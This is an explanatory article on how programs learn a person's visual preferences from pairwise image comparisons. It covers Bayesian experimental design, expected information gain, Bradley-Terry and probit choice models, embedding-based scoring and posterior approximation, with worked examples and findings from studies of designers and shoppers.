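# Choosing informative image pairs to learn a person's preferences

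## The task: learning a person's taste from pairs of images

Preference elicitation is the study of how to work out what someone wants from their answers to questions. With image pairs, a program shows a person two images at a time and asks which they prefer, or which is closer to something they have in mind. After a few dozen answers, the program has an estimate of the person's taste that it can use to rank images the person has never seen.

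The method suits people who know what they want but can't describe it. A shopper may have an ideal shoe in mind and lack the words for its toe or heel, but can still point to the closer of two shoes. *DiffBED* (Saravanan, Knowles and colleagues, 2026) gives this example for product recommendation, along with that of an eyewitness who cannot produce a picture of a suspect but can react to pictures of faces. UK police forces have used similar software. *Advances in Facial Composite Technology* explains that two such systems, EFIT-V and EvoFIT, depend more on recognition than on recall, so the witness need not describe the face before starting. In EvoFIT, the witness picks faces that resemble the target overall, and the software "breeds" new faces from those picks (*Do intoxicated witnesses produce poor facial composite images?*).

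Image generators raise the same difficulty. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants a picture of the street where she grew up. Prompts help at first, but many different images fit any one sentence, so at some point better wording stops helping. She can still tell when a new image is closer to the street she remembers. Developers of image generators also collect comparisons from volunteers on a larger scale and use them to train a reward model, a network that predicts which image people would choose. The reward model then guides the generator, but it predicts what people in general prefer, so it doesn't capture what Alice in particular wants.

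### Why pairs, and why so few of them

Instead of comparing pairs, a person could rate each image from 1 to 5. But people use such scales differently, and one person's use of the scale can change over a session. In *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, a 2007 paper on choosing materials for computer graphics, Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh give this drift as a reason to prefer comparisons, which need no scale. Research on aligning AI systems with the values of many people has settled on pairs for a similar reason. According to *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), asking people to report how much they value each option typically demands too much of them.

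Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres of Chinese painting, judged 150 paintings on five aesthetic dimensions, once with ratings and once in pairs. Agreement between experts, measured by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.795 for pairs and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for pairs in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and dimension. Each expert made 3,060 comparisons and only 250 ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. The study doesn't show how consistent one person is with themselves, which matters more for learning a shopper's taste, since that taste can differ from other people's without being mistaken.

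Pairwise choices don't show how much a person likes either item. A shopper who prefers the left shoe to the right may not want either, which is why Zhao and colleagues still needed ratings to fix an absolute scale. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) also argue that people answer unreliably when the two items are nearly identical or so different that they have no common ground for comparison.

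The larger problem is that people will answer only a limited number of questions. Fifty paintings make 1,225 possible pairs, and the experts in the painting study compared half of them for every dimension. Someone shopping for shoes won't do that. Brochu and colleagues thought that more than 50 questions would be unacceptable in a real application, and nearly twenty years later Rajagopalan and colleagues also take about 50 as the typical limit. Users in the Rajagopalan study also had to wait between rounds while the generator made new images.

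### The loop

Fifty answers only go far if each one bears on images outside the pair. An encoder makes this possible. It is a trained network that turns an image into a list of numbers, the image's embedding, in such a way that similar images get similar lists. One can think of embeddings as places on a map, though the map has many more than two directions. The person's taste is then another list of numbers, the preference vector, which marks the part of the map they favour. Nobody can observe it directly. The program has to infer it, in these steps:

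1. Start from a prior, a probability distribution over possible preference vectors before the person has answered anything. For a stranger, the prior spreads its probability widely.
2. Choose a pair of images whose comparison should reveal a lot about the vector. Statisticians call whatever the program shows in one round the design.
3. Ask the person which image they prefer.
4. Update. Vectors under which that answer was likely gain probability and the others lose it. The new distribution is the posterior.
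5. Go back to step 2, with the posterior in the place of the prior.
6. Stop when the budget runs out, when the posterior is narrow enough, or when the person sees the image they wanted.
7. Read out an estimate, for instance the average of the posterior, and rank images by it.

The procedure is adaptive because each pair depends on all the answers before it. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues report in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) that adaptive designs usually do better than questions fixed in advance.

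Suppose a shopper is either a boot person or a sandal person, and the program starts by giving each a probability of 50%. It shows a boot beside a sandal. People are not perfectly consistent, so assume a boot person picks the boot 80% of the time and a sandal person picks it 20% of the time. If the shopper picks the boot, the update raises the probability that they are a boot person from 50% to 80%.

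Entropy measures how much uncertainty remains, and its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. Eight equally likely tastes have three bits, since three yes-or-no questions with reliable answers would single out one of them. An 80:20 split has about 0.72 bits, so the shopper's answer removed 0.28 bits of the original one. A perfectly consistent shopper would have removed the whole bit. And if the program had shown two boots between which boot people and sandal people choose in the same proportions, the answer would have removed nothing, however hard the shopper found the choice. (For a preference vector, whose entries can take any value, the entropy itself depends on the units, but the drop from one round to the next does not.)

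A choice between two images has two possible answers, so it gives at most one bit of information on average. Questions with more possible answers can give more. In the face experiments of Saravanan and colleagues, a simulated witness ranked the best two of four images, which allows twelve answers and at most about 3.6 bits. Their simulated shoppers rated one shoe at a time from 1 to 5, which gives at most about 2.3 bits. Neither experiment used pairs, so their numbers may not carry over directly. Rajagopalan and colleagues deliberately moved further from pairs by letting users select any number of images from a larger set, and they accept that this requires somewhat more thought per round.

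### Expected information gain, Bayesian experimental design and "BED"

Step 2 requires a way to value a pair before the person answers. One criterion is expected information gain (EIG), the drop in entropy averaged over the answers the person might give. For the boot and the sandal, EIG is 0.28 bits, because either answer would shift the probabilities by the same amount.

The broader framework is Bayesian experimental design (BED). Rainforth and colleagues define it broadly as any method that chooses designs by their expected utility under the current probability model, where the utility depends on the posterior. Expected information gain (EIG) is the most common utility, so for most of their review they use "BED" to mean only maximising EIG.

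Saravanan and colleagues, who include Rainforth, use the label even more narrowly. In their charts, "BED" means only one baseline, direct optimisation, which changes a design's pixels by gradient steps to raise its EIG, without checking whether the result is a recognisable image. On faces, its designs had high EIG but were meaningless pixel noise, and they revealed almost nothing about the target. DiffBED, which does well in the same charts, is also a form of Bayesian experimental design, so the charts don't show that the framework fails on images, though a quick look could suggest it. DiffBED also uses EIG, but to steer an image generator, which keeps the images realistic.

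All of these rules should be compared with random selection, which draws pairs uniformly from a set of acceptable images. A random run still learns the person's taste because it keeps the rest of the loop, including the update and the read-out. The gap between its results and those of a more sophisticated rule therefore measures the benefit of choosing pairs carefully. Random selection also has an advantage over direct optimisation, because every image it shows is real or at least plausible. Some existing methods use it in a neighbouring field, the search for trade-offs between conflicting goals. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) reviews how programs in that field question decision makers. Only two of the reviewed methods took into account how informative a question might be. The rest asked at random,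 showed a varied sample or kept returning to the current best solution.

### From handwriting to generated images

Paired comparison began as a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone wanted to place handwriting specimens and children's drawings on a scale of excellence. He noticed that a person who compares the same two specimens on different occasions does not always give the same answer, and he used this inconsistency to measure the distance between them. If one specimen beats another 99% of the time, they must be far apart on the scale, and if it wins 55% of the time, they must be close. Modern choice models, the formulas that turn two images' scores into a probability of choosing the first image, keep this idea.

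Ralph Bradley came to the subject from taste testing, where comparing items in pairs also tires the palate less. The model he published with Milton Terry in 1952 gives each item a worth and makes the probability of choosing it depend on its share of the pair's total. Bradley (1982) acknowledges in *Paired Comparisons* that Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model for chess in 1929. In one example from 1952, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, judging every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose diet one in one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven. Their pooled answers made the diets look nearly equal, although neither judge's own answers did. The data set is tiny, but it shows a reason to estimate each person's taste separately.

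Thurstone and Bradley worked on analysing answers that had already been collected. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) introduced a way to value an experiment before running it, combining Claude Shannon's measure of information with a prior over the unknown quantity. Today's EIG is based on that measure.

In 2007, Brochu and colleagues applied adaptive questions to images. Their system is for an artist who wants a surface to look a certain way and would otherwise have to adjust sliders such as "Fresnel reflectance coefficient" by trial and error. It shows two spheres in different materials, and the artist clicks on the better one. The program then updates its model of the artist's preferences and renders another pair. The first four pairs are fixed. After that, each pair contains the program's best guess so far and the image it rates most worth trying.

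The gallery had only a few parameters, and any sensible setting of them gave a picture of a sphere. Work from 2026 replaces the renderer with a diffusion model, a network that makes an image by removing noise from random static in many small steps. Rajagopalan and colleagues adjust a small set of controls inside such a model. Saravanan and colleagues design whole 512 by 512 images, each made up of more than 750,000 numbers. Almost all combinations of those numbers give static.

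### Learning the whole vector, or finding one image

The answers can be used to learn a person's whole preference vector or to find the one image they want. A shop that recommends from a changing catalogue needs the whole vector, since next season's shoes could fall anywhere in the feature space, while the witness needs only one face. Lindley had the first aim, and considered experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. *Preference Galleries for Material Design*, a poster by Brochu, Ghosh and de Freitas on the sphere gallery, calls the two approaches entropy minimisation and utility maximisation, and takes the second. An artist looking for brushed metal gains little from comparing kinds of plastic, so the model can remain uncertain about which plastics the artist prefers.

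Brochu and colleagues tested this on five people, who had to find a given target among 38 materials by clicking on whichever sphere looked more like it. They ran 50 trials with each of three rules for choosing images. The rule based on expected improvement, meaning how far a new image might beat the best one so far, took 8.56 clicks on average. A rule that chose images where the model was most uncertain took 17.87, and a randomised spread over the parameter space took 18.40. The uncertainty rule is suited to learning the whole function, but it was hardly better than the random spread at finding one image. Brochu and colleagues suspected that it kept choosing materials from the corners of the space, where the answers added little. This rule was not EIG, though, so the result does not show how well EIG would do.

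EIG can serve either goal, because we can choose which quantity to learn about. Rainforth and colleagues mention the location of a function's optimum as one possibility. The two goals are also more similar with a preference vector than they were in the sphere gallery. Brochu's model allowed a person's valuation to have several separate peaks, and mapping all of them was wasted effort for someone who wanted only the highest. If an image's score is its similarity to a single vector, learning the vector also locates the best image. But the shopper who wants one pair of shoes can stop as soon as it appears on the screen, when the posterior may still be quite wide.

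## Scoring an image by its similarity to a preference vector

After each answer, the program has to calculate how probable that answer was under each candidate preference vector. It uses a formula to score both images for that vector, then a choice model to turn the two scores into a probability.

### Three scores

Write x for the list of numbers that describes an image and v for the preference vector. The simplest score is a weighted sum of named attributes:

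score = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ, or v · x for short

Each x measures one attribute, and the matching v is how much the person values it, which is negative if they dislike it. For an experiment with pairs of faces, Saravanan and colleagues chose 23 attributes, including eyeglasses, grey hair and smiling. They described each face by the 23 probabilities that a classifier network estimated, one for the presence of each attribute.

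Cosine similarity needs no list of attributes:

score = (v · x) / (|v| |x|)

The bars stand for the length of a vector. The score depends on the angle between v and x. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The vector x is an embedding, and its individual numbers have no agreed meaning. Saravanan and colleagues used this score when their simulated users searched for a face or a shoe, and represented each image with 64 numbers.

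The psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced a different idea in 1950, the ideal point:

score = −|x − v|²

Now v is where the person's perfect image would be, and an image scores lower the farther it is from v in any direction.

These formulas can rank the same images differently. Suppose two numbers, heel height and shine, describe a shoe, and a shopper's preference vector is (1, 1).

| Shoe (heel, shine) | Weighted sum | Cosine similarity | Minus squared distance |
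|---|---|---|---|
| Modest (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Extreme (3, 3) | 6 | 1 | −8 |
| High but dull (2, 0) | 2 | 0.71 | −2 |

The weighted sum ranks the extreme shoe first, because more of a liked attribute always raises the score. Cosine similarity gives it the same score as the modest shoe, because their attributes are in the same proportions. Squared distance ranks it last.

If all embeddings have the same length, the three rankings agree. To see why, expand the squared distance:

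|x − v|² = |x|² + |v|² − 2 v · x

When |x| is the same for every image, only the last term differs between images, so the image with the smallest distance also has the largest weighted sum. Cosine similarity divides that sum by a constant, which doesn't change the order. Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1, so the choice between the formulas matters much less, but this scaling would turn the modest and the extreme shoe into the same point.

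A weighted sum is easy to interpret, so a shop can tell the shopper what it has learned and let them correct it. But someone has to name the right attributes first; when nobody can, Saravanan and colleagues suggest cosine similarity. Squared distance suits qualities such as heel height, where the best amount is often somewhere in the middle.

In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a method that learns many people's tastes together. On Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of people's choices between generated images, the ideal-point version predicted 69.3% of choices and the version based on cosine similarity predicted 71.1%. The versions also handle the text prompt differently, so the difference in scoring may not explain the gap. Chen and colleagues recommend the cosine version as the default, partly because the ideal-point version can take more work to tune.

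### From two scores to a choice

Most of the recent work uses the Bradley-Terry model. With s(A) and s(B) for the two scores and β for the sharpness, it is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [s(A) − s(B)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Each time β times the score difference grows by 1, the odds of picking A grow by a factor of about 2.7. This is the same model as Bradley and Terry's shares of worth, if an image's worth is exp(β × score).

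The probit model builds on the inconsistency that Thurstone noticed. Suppose that a person's impression of each image varies around its score, following a normal distribution. The person picks A whenever A's impression happens to be the stronger one, which gives:

P(A over B) = Φ(β [s(A) − s(B)])

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If we divide the sharpness by about 1.7 to put the two models on the same scale, their probabilities never differ by more than one percentage point. But the ratio between them can be large for very unequal pairs. When Bradley-Terry gives the worse image a 0.25% chance of being chosen, the matching probit model gives it about 0.02%, so an accidental click on that image counts as much stronger evidence under probit.

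In the general case described by Chen and colleagues, the probability that a person prefers one image to another can be any increasing function of the difference between the images' scores, as long as swapping the images swaps the probabilities. Because such a function depends only on that difference, it can't account for people answering less reliably when two images have little in common.

### Four tastes and four images

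The calculations from here on use a small example in which images are placed on a map, with warmer colours towards the east and more ornate designs towards the north. The shopper has one of four tastes, East, North, West or South, each with a probability of 1/4 at the start. There are four images. A points east, B west, C north and D south. The tastes and images are all vectors of length 1. The score is cosine similarity, the choice model is Bradley-Terry and the sharpness is 2.

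For a shopper with the East taste, A scores 1 and B scores −1. The difference is 2, and multiplying it by the sharpness of 2 gives 4. The probability that the shopper chooses A is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−4)) = 0.982. The other probabilities are calculated the same way.

| Taste | Picks A over B | Picks A over C |
|---|---|---|
| East | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| North | 0.5 | 0.119 |
| West | 0.018 | 0.119 |
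| South | 0.5 | 0.881 |

North and South are shoppers who care only about ornament, so they have no reason to prefer the warm image A to the cool image B and choose between them at random. South likes plain things and prefers A to C, because C is ornate and A is neither plain nor ornate.

A real preference vector could point in any direction on the map. A taste halfway between East and North would be (0.71, 0.71), and it would give A and C the same score. This example uses only four tastes, so the sums can be done by hand.

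### How sharp, and why length drops out

The sharpness determines how strongly one answer favors one taste over another. Suppose the shopper picks B over A. At a sharpness of 2, that answer is 55 times as probable under West as under East. At 0.2 it is only 1.5 times as probable, so the program would need many more answers to tell the two tastes apart. At 10 the ratio is about 485 million.

People sometimes click on the wrong image. If East and West shoppers do so once in 50 times, the true ratio is 49, but a program with a sharpness of 10 would treat one slip by an East shopper as near-proof that the shopper is not East. West would rise to 50%, and North and South would keep 25% each. A later choice of A over B would nearly eliminate West as well instead of undoing the mistake, leaving the program split between North and South, the two tastes that choose at random between these images. One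 remedy is to build a small chance of a random answer into the choice model, which limits how far one answer can move the estimate. Saravanan and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a higher sharpness narrows the posterior faster but increases misspecification (the mismatch between the choice model and how people actually answer) if people are less consistent than the model implies.

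The right sharpness depends on the encoder. In the example, cosines range from −1 to 1, but two random directions in 64 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of around ±0.125. At a sharpness of 2, a person would pick the better of two typical images only about 59% of the time. A sharpness of 10, which Saravanan and colleagues used for faces, raises this to about 85%, and 50 raises it above 99.9%. They also tried 25 and 50, and DiffBED's lead over random selection grew. But their simulated witnesses became more consistent along with the model, so those runs don't test what happens when a program overestimates how consistent a real witness is.

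Cosine scoring divides by |v|, so only the direction of the preference vector v affects the scores. Saravanan and colleagues therefore start from a prior that treats all directions as equally likely and keep every vector at length 1. They do the same for their weighted sum of face attributes, where the length does affect the scores. Doubling v there has exactly the same effect as doubling the sharpness, so no set of answers could distinguish the two. With the length fixed, the vector represents what a person prefers, and the sharpness represents how reliably they choose it. The program cannot distinguish a shopper who hardly cares from one who cares but clicks carelessly.

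Fixing the length of a 64-number preference vector leaves 63 free numbers. Fifty choices between two images give at most fifty bits, which is less than one bit per free number. The estimate won't be precise, but it can still be useful because an approximate direction is enough to rank many images.

### What the encoder leaves out

A preference vector can't capture a feature that the encoder doesn't represent. *CLAY* (2026) presents a method that adapts visual similarity to whatever aspect of an image the user names. The method can't recover attributes that were never in the embedding, and the paper points out that CLIP, a widely used encoder trained on images and their captions, is biased toward large objects over small ones. If a shopper chooses shoes by the buckle and the encoder doesn't represent buckles, the shopper's answers will look random.

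In other cases the network detects a feature, but its final embedding barely reflects it. *Rethinking Perceptual Similarity for Remote Sensing* (2026) altered aerial and satellite images by growing amounts and measured the cosine between embeddings from a version of CLIP made for such images. The cosine stayed flat for moderate changes in contrast, copied texture and inserted objects. A score taken from earlier layers of the same network responded early to these changes. The two scores also used different formulas, so the choice of layers may not fully explain the difference.

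Similarity between two whole images can also mix many qualities together. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) found that in SigLIP and SigLIP2, two encoders similar to CLIP, many pairs of images from the same class were less similar than some pairs from different classes. For example, two photographs of cats can be less similar than a photograph of a cat and one of a dog. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since photographs of cats differ in pose, colour and background. The mixing matters more for the witness, whose target is an image, than for the shopper, whose preference vector can point in a direction that matches no single image and so can represent one quality without the others.

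Some researchers blame cosine similarity itself, which gives a perfect score only when two vectors are proportional. Ai (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, proposes a measure that gives a perfect score whenever the entries of the two vectors rank in the same order. Across 11 text encoders, it matched human judgements of sentence similarity better than cosine did. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a way to check whether cosine is reliable for a particular encoder, based on anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to crowd into a narrow part of the space. Both papers study similarity between texts rather than people's tastes. Crowding may also do less damage to a choice model, because the model uses only the difference between two scores. If all embeddings have length 1, any component they share cancels out. The remaining differences are small,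 so the sharpness has to rise to compensate.

### Tastes that one vector cannot hold

Suppose a shopper likes black boots and white sandals but dislikes white boots and black sandals. If the program describes shoes by one number for colour and one for type, no weighted sum of the two numbers can express these preferences. The scores of the two liked shoes always have the same total as the scores of the two disliked ones, so the liked shoes can't both score higher than the disliked ones. An extra attribute for the combination of colour and type would solve the problem, but someone would have to think of adding it.

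An encoder might supply such combinations by itself, but *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit for encoders that place images and captions in one space and compare them by cosine. No such space can represent the basic content of a scene and also keep track of which attribute belongs to which object. The same is true of basic content and spatial relations, and of basic content and negation. The proof first shows that the embedding of an image with two objects has to be the sum of the objects' own embeddings, scaled back to length 1. If attributes add up in the same way, a red boot beside a blue bag gets the same embedding as a blue boot beside a red bag. The result on negation matters less here because a preference vector can point away from yellow coats, even though a search engine built on CLIP may return them when someone asks for "not a yellow coat".

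People can also like several unrelated things. *Premier* (2026), a method for personalising image generators, reports that the preferences of a single user in its test data are often quite diverse. In the running example, a shopper might love both warm and cool colours and dislike only the dull ones in between. No preference vector can score both A and B highly, because B's score is always A's score with the sign reversed. Averaging A and B doesn't help, because the result is a vector of length zero, which has no direction. An ideal point fails too, because the point midway between the two favourites is the dull colour the shopper dislikes. Brochu's sphere gallery could represent several peaks, but its model had to learn each person's valuation from scratch.

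Even with the best possible encoder, a vector of limited size can't express every taste. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied which sets of k items, out of n, can be the top k for some vector. They required a gap of at least 2γ between the lowest score in the set and the highest score outside it. If every possible set is to come out on top for some vector, the number of dimensions d must satisfy:

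d ≥ ln(number of possible sets) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

Each set needs its own vector, the gap forces those vectors apart, and only a limited number of well-separated vectors fit on a sphere. With γ at 0.1, returning every possible top ten from 1,000 items takes at least 23 dimensions, and returning every possible top hundred from a million takes at least 425. Real requirements are higher. Weller and colleagues let an optimiser place the items freely, with no encoder involved, and the curve they fitted to the results implies that 64 dimensions can return every possible top two only up to about 1,400 items. They worked with text, but the argument also holds for images.

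How much this matters depends on how arbitrary people's tastes are. Most of those sets would be strange, such as one hiking boot and one ballet shoe preferred to everything else in the shop. The theorem matters more for search engines, which have to handle any query, than for a program that only needs to represent people's actual tastes.

All three scores are also computed for each image alone, before any comparison. A shopper might instead compare two boots by their heels but a boot and a sandal by the weather they suit. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested whether joint comparison helps. They recruited ten professional designers, in two groups of five, to compare posters, logos, social media posts and other graphics made by four image generators. One group judged overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typography. The other judged overall preference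 and how well the colours, layout and text followed the written brief. Each of the nine criteria had 80 briefs, and the designers compared all six pairs of the four images made for each brief.

The researchers then trained small networks on top of a fixed encoder to predict which image most of the five designers preferred. A network that scored each image separately, with a sharpness learned from the data, was right on 58.3% of held-out pairs. A network that took both embeddings as input together was right on 61.1%. A randomly chosen designer agreed with the majority on 74.1% of pairs.

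Most of the gain came from pairs where the designers had split three to two. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 55.8% to 60.2%, while accuracy on unanimous pairs fell from 67.7% to 65.3%. The gain was small, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers also put the criterion into the joint network's text input, which lowered the network's accuracy to 58.6%, close to that of separate scoring. A joint network also can't rank a catalogue directly, because it doesn't score images individually.

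Zhu and colleagues also found that no individual designer's judgements contained a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This favours giving each image a separate score, which doesn't allow cycles. But the designers kept comparing until their ranking settled, which may have removed some cycles.

### How much people disagree

A shop needs to question each customer only if customers' tastes differ, since otherwise it could learn one vector from all of them. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) reports 12,000 judgements by 20 professional designers, who each judged the same 600 pairs of app screens. AI models had generated the screens from 100 written descriptions. Two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25.

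Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Some wanted calm screens with few options, and others wanted more information at once. Some found light themes trustworthy, while others thought dark ones looked more premium. They also differed on decorative pictures and on how prominent the main button should be. A preference vector can represent these differences if the encoder captures density, brightness and decoration.

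Peng and colleagues then tested whether these differences were stable enough to predict. They used an encoder for app screens that scores a screen by the cosine between its embedding and that of a text description. For each designer, they adjusted the encoder's last layer using 360 of that designer's answers. The personal models predicted 60.2% of their designers' remaining choices, compared with 57.5% for a single model trained on everyone's answers, which were twenty times as many. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) found a similar margin on generated images, with 66.3% for a personalised model and 64.3% for HPSv3, which scores images the same way for everyone.

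So personal taste is real, but both gains are only two or three percentage points. With 2,400 test judgements in DesignPref, chance alone could shift either of its figures by about one point. Its 360 answers are far more than a shopper will give, and Peng and colleagues didn't test smaller amounts. They noticed that some designers changed their minds while deciding, but didn't measure how often designers contradict themselves, so it's unclear how much of the remaining 40% a better model could predict.

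The TASTE designers disagreed to a similar degree. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones, ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for whether the text followed the brief. People agree about as much on sushi and films. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the designers fell into groups with opposite tastes. If they did, majority votes should often form cycles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Random rankings would produce cycles for 21% of briefs, but the actual rates were 6% to 15%, so the researchers concluded that the designers shared a weak common ranking, plus individual noise.

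That is stronger evidence against sharply opposed camps than against personal taste. Each designer judged each pair only once, so what looks like noise could be a lasting preference of that designer. Circles would also be rare if tastes varied gradually around a common centre. DesignPref is better evidence about personal taste because it tested whether its personal models could predict new choices.

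Instructions affect agreement too. In the Pick-a-Pic training data, people who judged the same pair agreed 94% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the rules the volunteers had to follow when choosing. If so, the data mostly reflect those rules, which limits what we can learn about individual taste from their own comparison of scores on Pick-a-Pic.

If people differ but still have a lot in common, the program doesn't have to learn all 64 numbers from one shopper. In *PIPE*, Ryu, Hsu and colleagues model a person's score for an image as a weighted sum of the scores that K base types of user would give it. Only the K weights differ from person to person. They fit these weights to the person's choices by logistic regression, which is equivalent to fitting a Bradley-Terry model with the weights as its unknowns. The weights then steer an image generator, whose pictures won 66.2%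 of comparisons against SDXL, the generator without personalisation, and 63.2% against an earlier personalised method. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does something similar, with existing scoring models in place of user types. It predicted about 90% of held-out choices, but its users were simulated and chose by the same kind of weighted sum, so the test shows that a program can recover the weights, but not whether real people choose that way.

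PAL also builds each person's taste from K prototypes, and learns the prototypes from everyone's answers. Chen and colleagues proved that, once there are enough other users, the number of answers needed from each person grows with K instead of with the size of the embedding. In a test on text summaries, ten answers from a new user were enough to predict 91.6% of their choices, compared with 92.8% for users already in the training data. The test was easy, because one artificial group always preferred longer summaries and the other always preferred shorter ones. The weights in PAL can't be negative and must add up to 1, so every taste it can represent lies between the prototypes. A shopper whose taste lies outside that range will get a poor fit however many questions they answer.

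## Updating the estimate after each answer

The program updates its estimate with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each candidate preference vector by the probability of the observed answer under that vector, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the shopper in the running example picks A, the warm image, over C, the ornate one.

| Taste | Before | Probability of picking A | Product | After |
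|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.25 | 0.881 | 0.220 | 0.440 |
| North | 0.25 | 0.119 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| West | 0.25 | 0.119 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| South | 0.25 | 0.881 | 0.220 | 0.440 |

The products add up to 0.5, so the program divides each by 0.5. Entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.527. East and South remain equal because this answer was equally likely under both. Comparing A with B would separate them. If the shopper picked A again, East would rise to 0.633, South would fall to 0.322 and West would fall to 0.002.

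A single answer can also increase uncertainty. If the program showed A and C a second time and the shopper picked C, the two answers would cancel out and entropy would return to 2 bits.

After n answers, the posterior is:

posterior(v) = prior(v) × P(answer 1 | v) × … × P(answer n | v) / Z

Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The order of the answers doesn't affect the estimate. The formula assumes that each answer depends only on the pair and the person's taste, so the estimate becomes unreliable if the person's taste changes during the session.

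### Why programs approximate

With four tastes, Z is a sum of four products. But a preference vector of 64 numbers can point in any direction, so Z becomes an integral over a 63-dimensional surface. Approximating it on a grid with ten values per dimension would require 10⁶³ points.

If numerical ratings are a weighted sum plus normally distributed errors, and the prior is normal, the posterior is also normal, and standard formulas give its mean and spread. A choice between two images instead multiplies the prior by an S-shaped curve, so the posterior is not normal.

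The posterior has an exact formula when choices follow a probit model, the score is a weighted sum and the prior is normal. *Bayesian Conjugacy in Probit, Tobit, Multinomial Probit and Extensions* (Anceschi, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) explains that this posterior belongs to a family of skewed normal distributions. The preference vector can have any number of entries, but the calculation involves normal probabilities in as many dimensions as there are answers. This is practical for up to a few hundred answers, so fifty would be easy to handle. However, the formula doesn't cover Bradley-Terry choices or vectors with a fixed length, and DiffBED uses both.

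### Laplace approximation and Markov chains

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution. The program finds the most probable vector, measures how sharply the log of the posterior curves there, and uses the normal distribution with the same peak and curvature. For a vector of 64 numbers, this takes a short optimisation and a 64 by 64 matrix. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still uses this method.

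The Laplace approximation can be inaccurate because it uses a normal distribution, which is symmetric, while the posterior often isn't. For example, a single unknown weight has a standard normal prior, and two images differ by 1 in the matching attribute. The person picks the image with more of the attribute, and the choice model is probit with a sharpness of 10. The exact posterior has a mean of 0.79 and gives a 3% chance that the weight is negative. The Laplace approximation has a mean of 0.24 and gives a 27% chance.

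*Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) concludes that Laplace usually approximates such posteriors very poorly. Its exact method found good options in fewer steps and less computing time. Expectation propagation fits a normal distribution by refining the contribution of one answer at a time. It is more accurate than Laplace but slower, according to *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020). The exact posterior outperformed both in the experiments in *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020). The skew tends to fade as answers accumulate, but fifty answers may be too few.

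Fixing the vector's length causes another problem. If a shopper picks A over B once and B over A once, the most probable directions on the map are North and South. A Laplace approximation would cover only one of them.

Markov chain sampling doesn't assume that the posterior has a particular shape. The program takes a random walk through the space of vectors, following a rule that makes it visit regions in proportion to their posterior probability. The rule uses the ratio of two vectors' probabilities, so Z cancels out. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) uses this method with a preference vector that is an ideal point. The posterior in that model has only one peak, which makes sampling easier. The program has to draw a new batch of samples after every answer, while the person waits.

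Their simulations also suggest that a good update helps even when pairs are chosen at random. The simulations used an embedding of 10,000 foods and drew simulated people's ideal points at random. Random pairs with a Bayesian update located these points more accurately than two earlier methods that chose pairs actively but had no probability model of mistaken answers. When the simulated people made mistakes in a different way than the program assumed, accuracy fell, but the methods' relative accuracy changed little.

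### Gaussian processes for tastes that are not linear

Capturing the taste of someone who loves warm and cool colours but dislikes the dull ones in between requires a more flexible model, such as a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over scoring functions, usually set up so that images with similar embeddings get similar scores. The functions can have several peaks, as in Brochu's sphere gallery.

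An answer about A and B then changes the expected scores of other images as well. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derive the change for a probit choice of A over B, with scores scaled so that the sharpness is 1:

change in expected s(x) = [φ(τ) / Φ(τ)] × Cov[s(x), s(A) − s(B)] / √(Var[s(A) − s(B)] + 1)

Here τ is the expected value of s(A) − s(B) divided by the same square root, φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(τ) is the probability that the program gave to the answer. The covariance is positive for images whose scores tend to be high when A beats B, so their estimated scores go up. Less likely answers move the scores more. With the same variances, an answer with a predicted probability of 5% moves them 19 times as far as one with a predicted probability of 95%. The formula is exact for one answer if the current distribution is Gaussian. After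 that answer the distribution is skewed, so the program has to approximate it with a Gaussian again before the next one.

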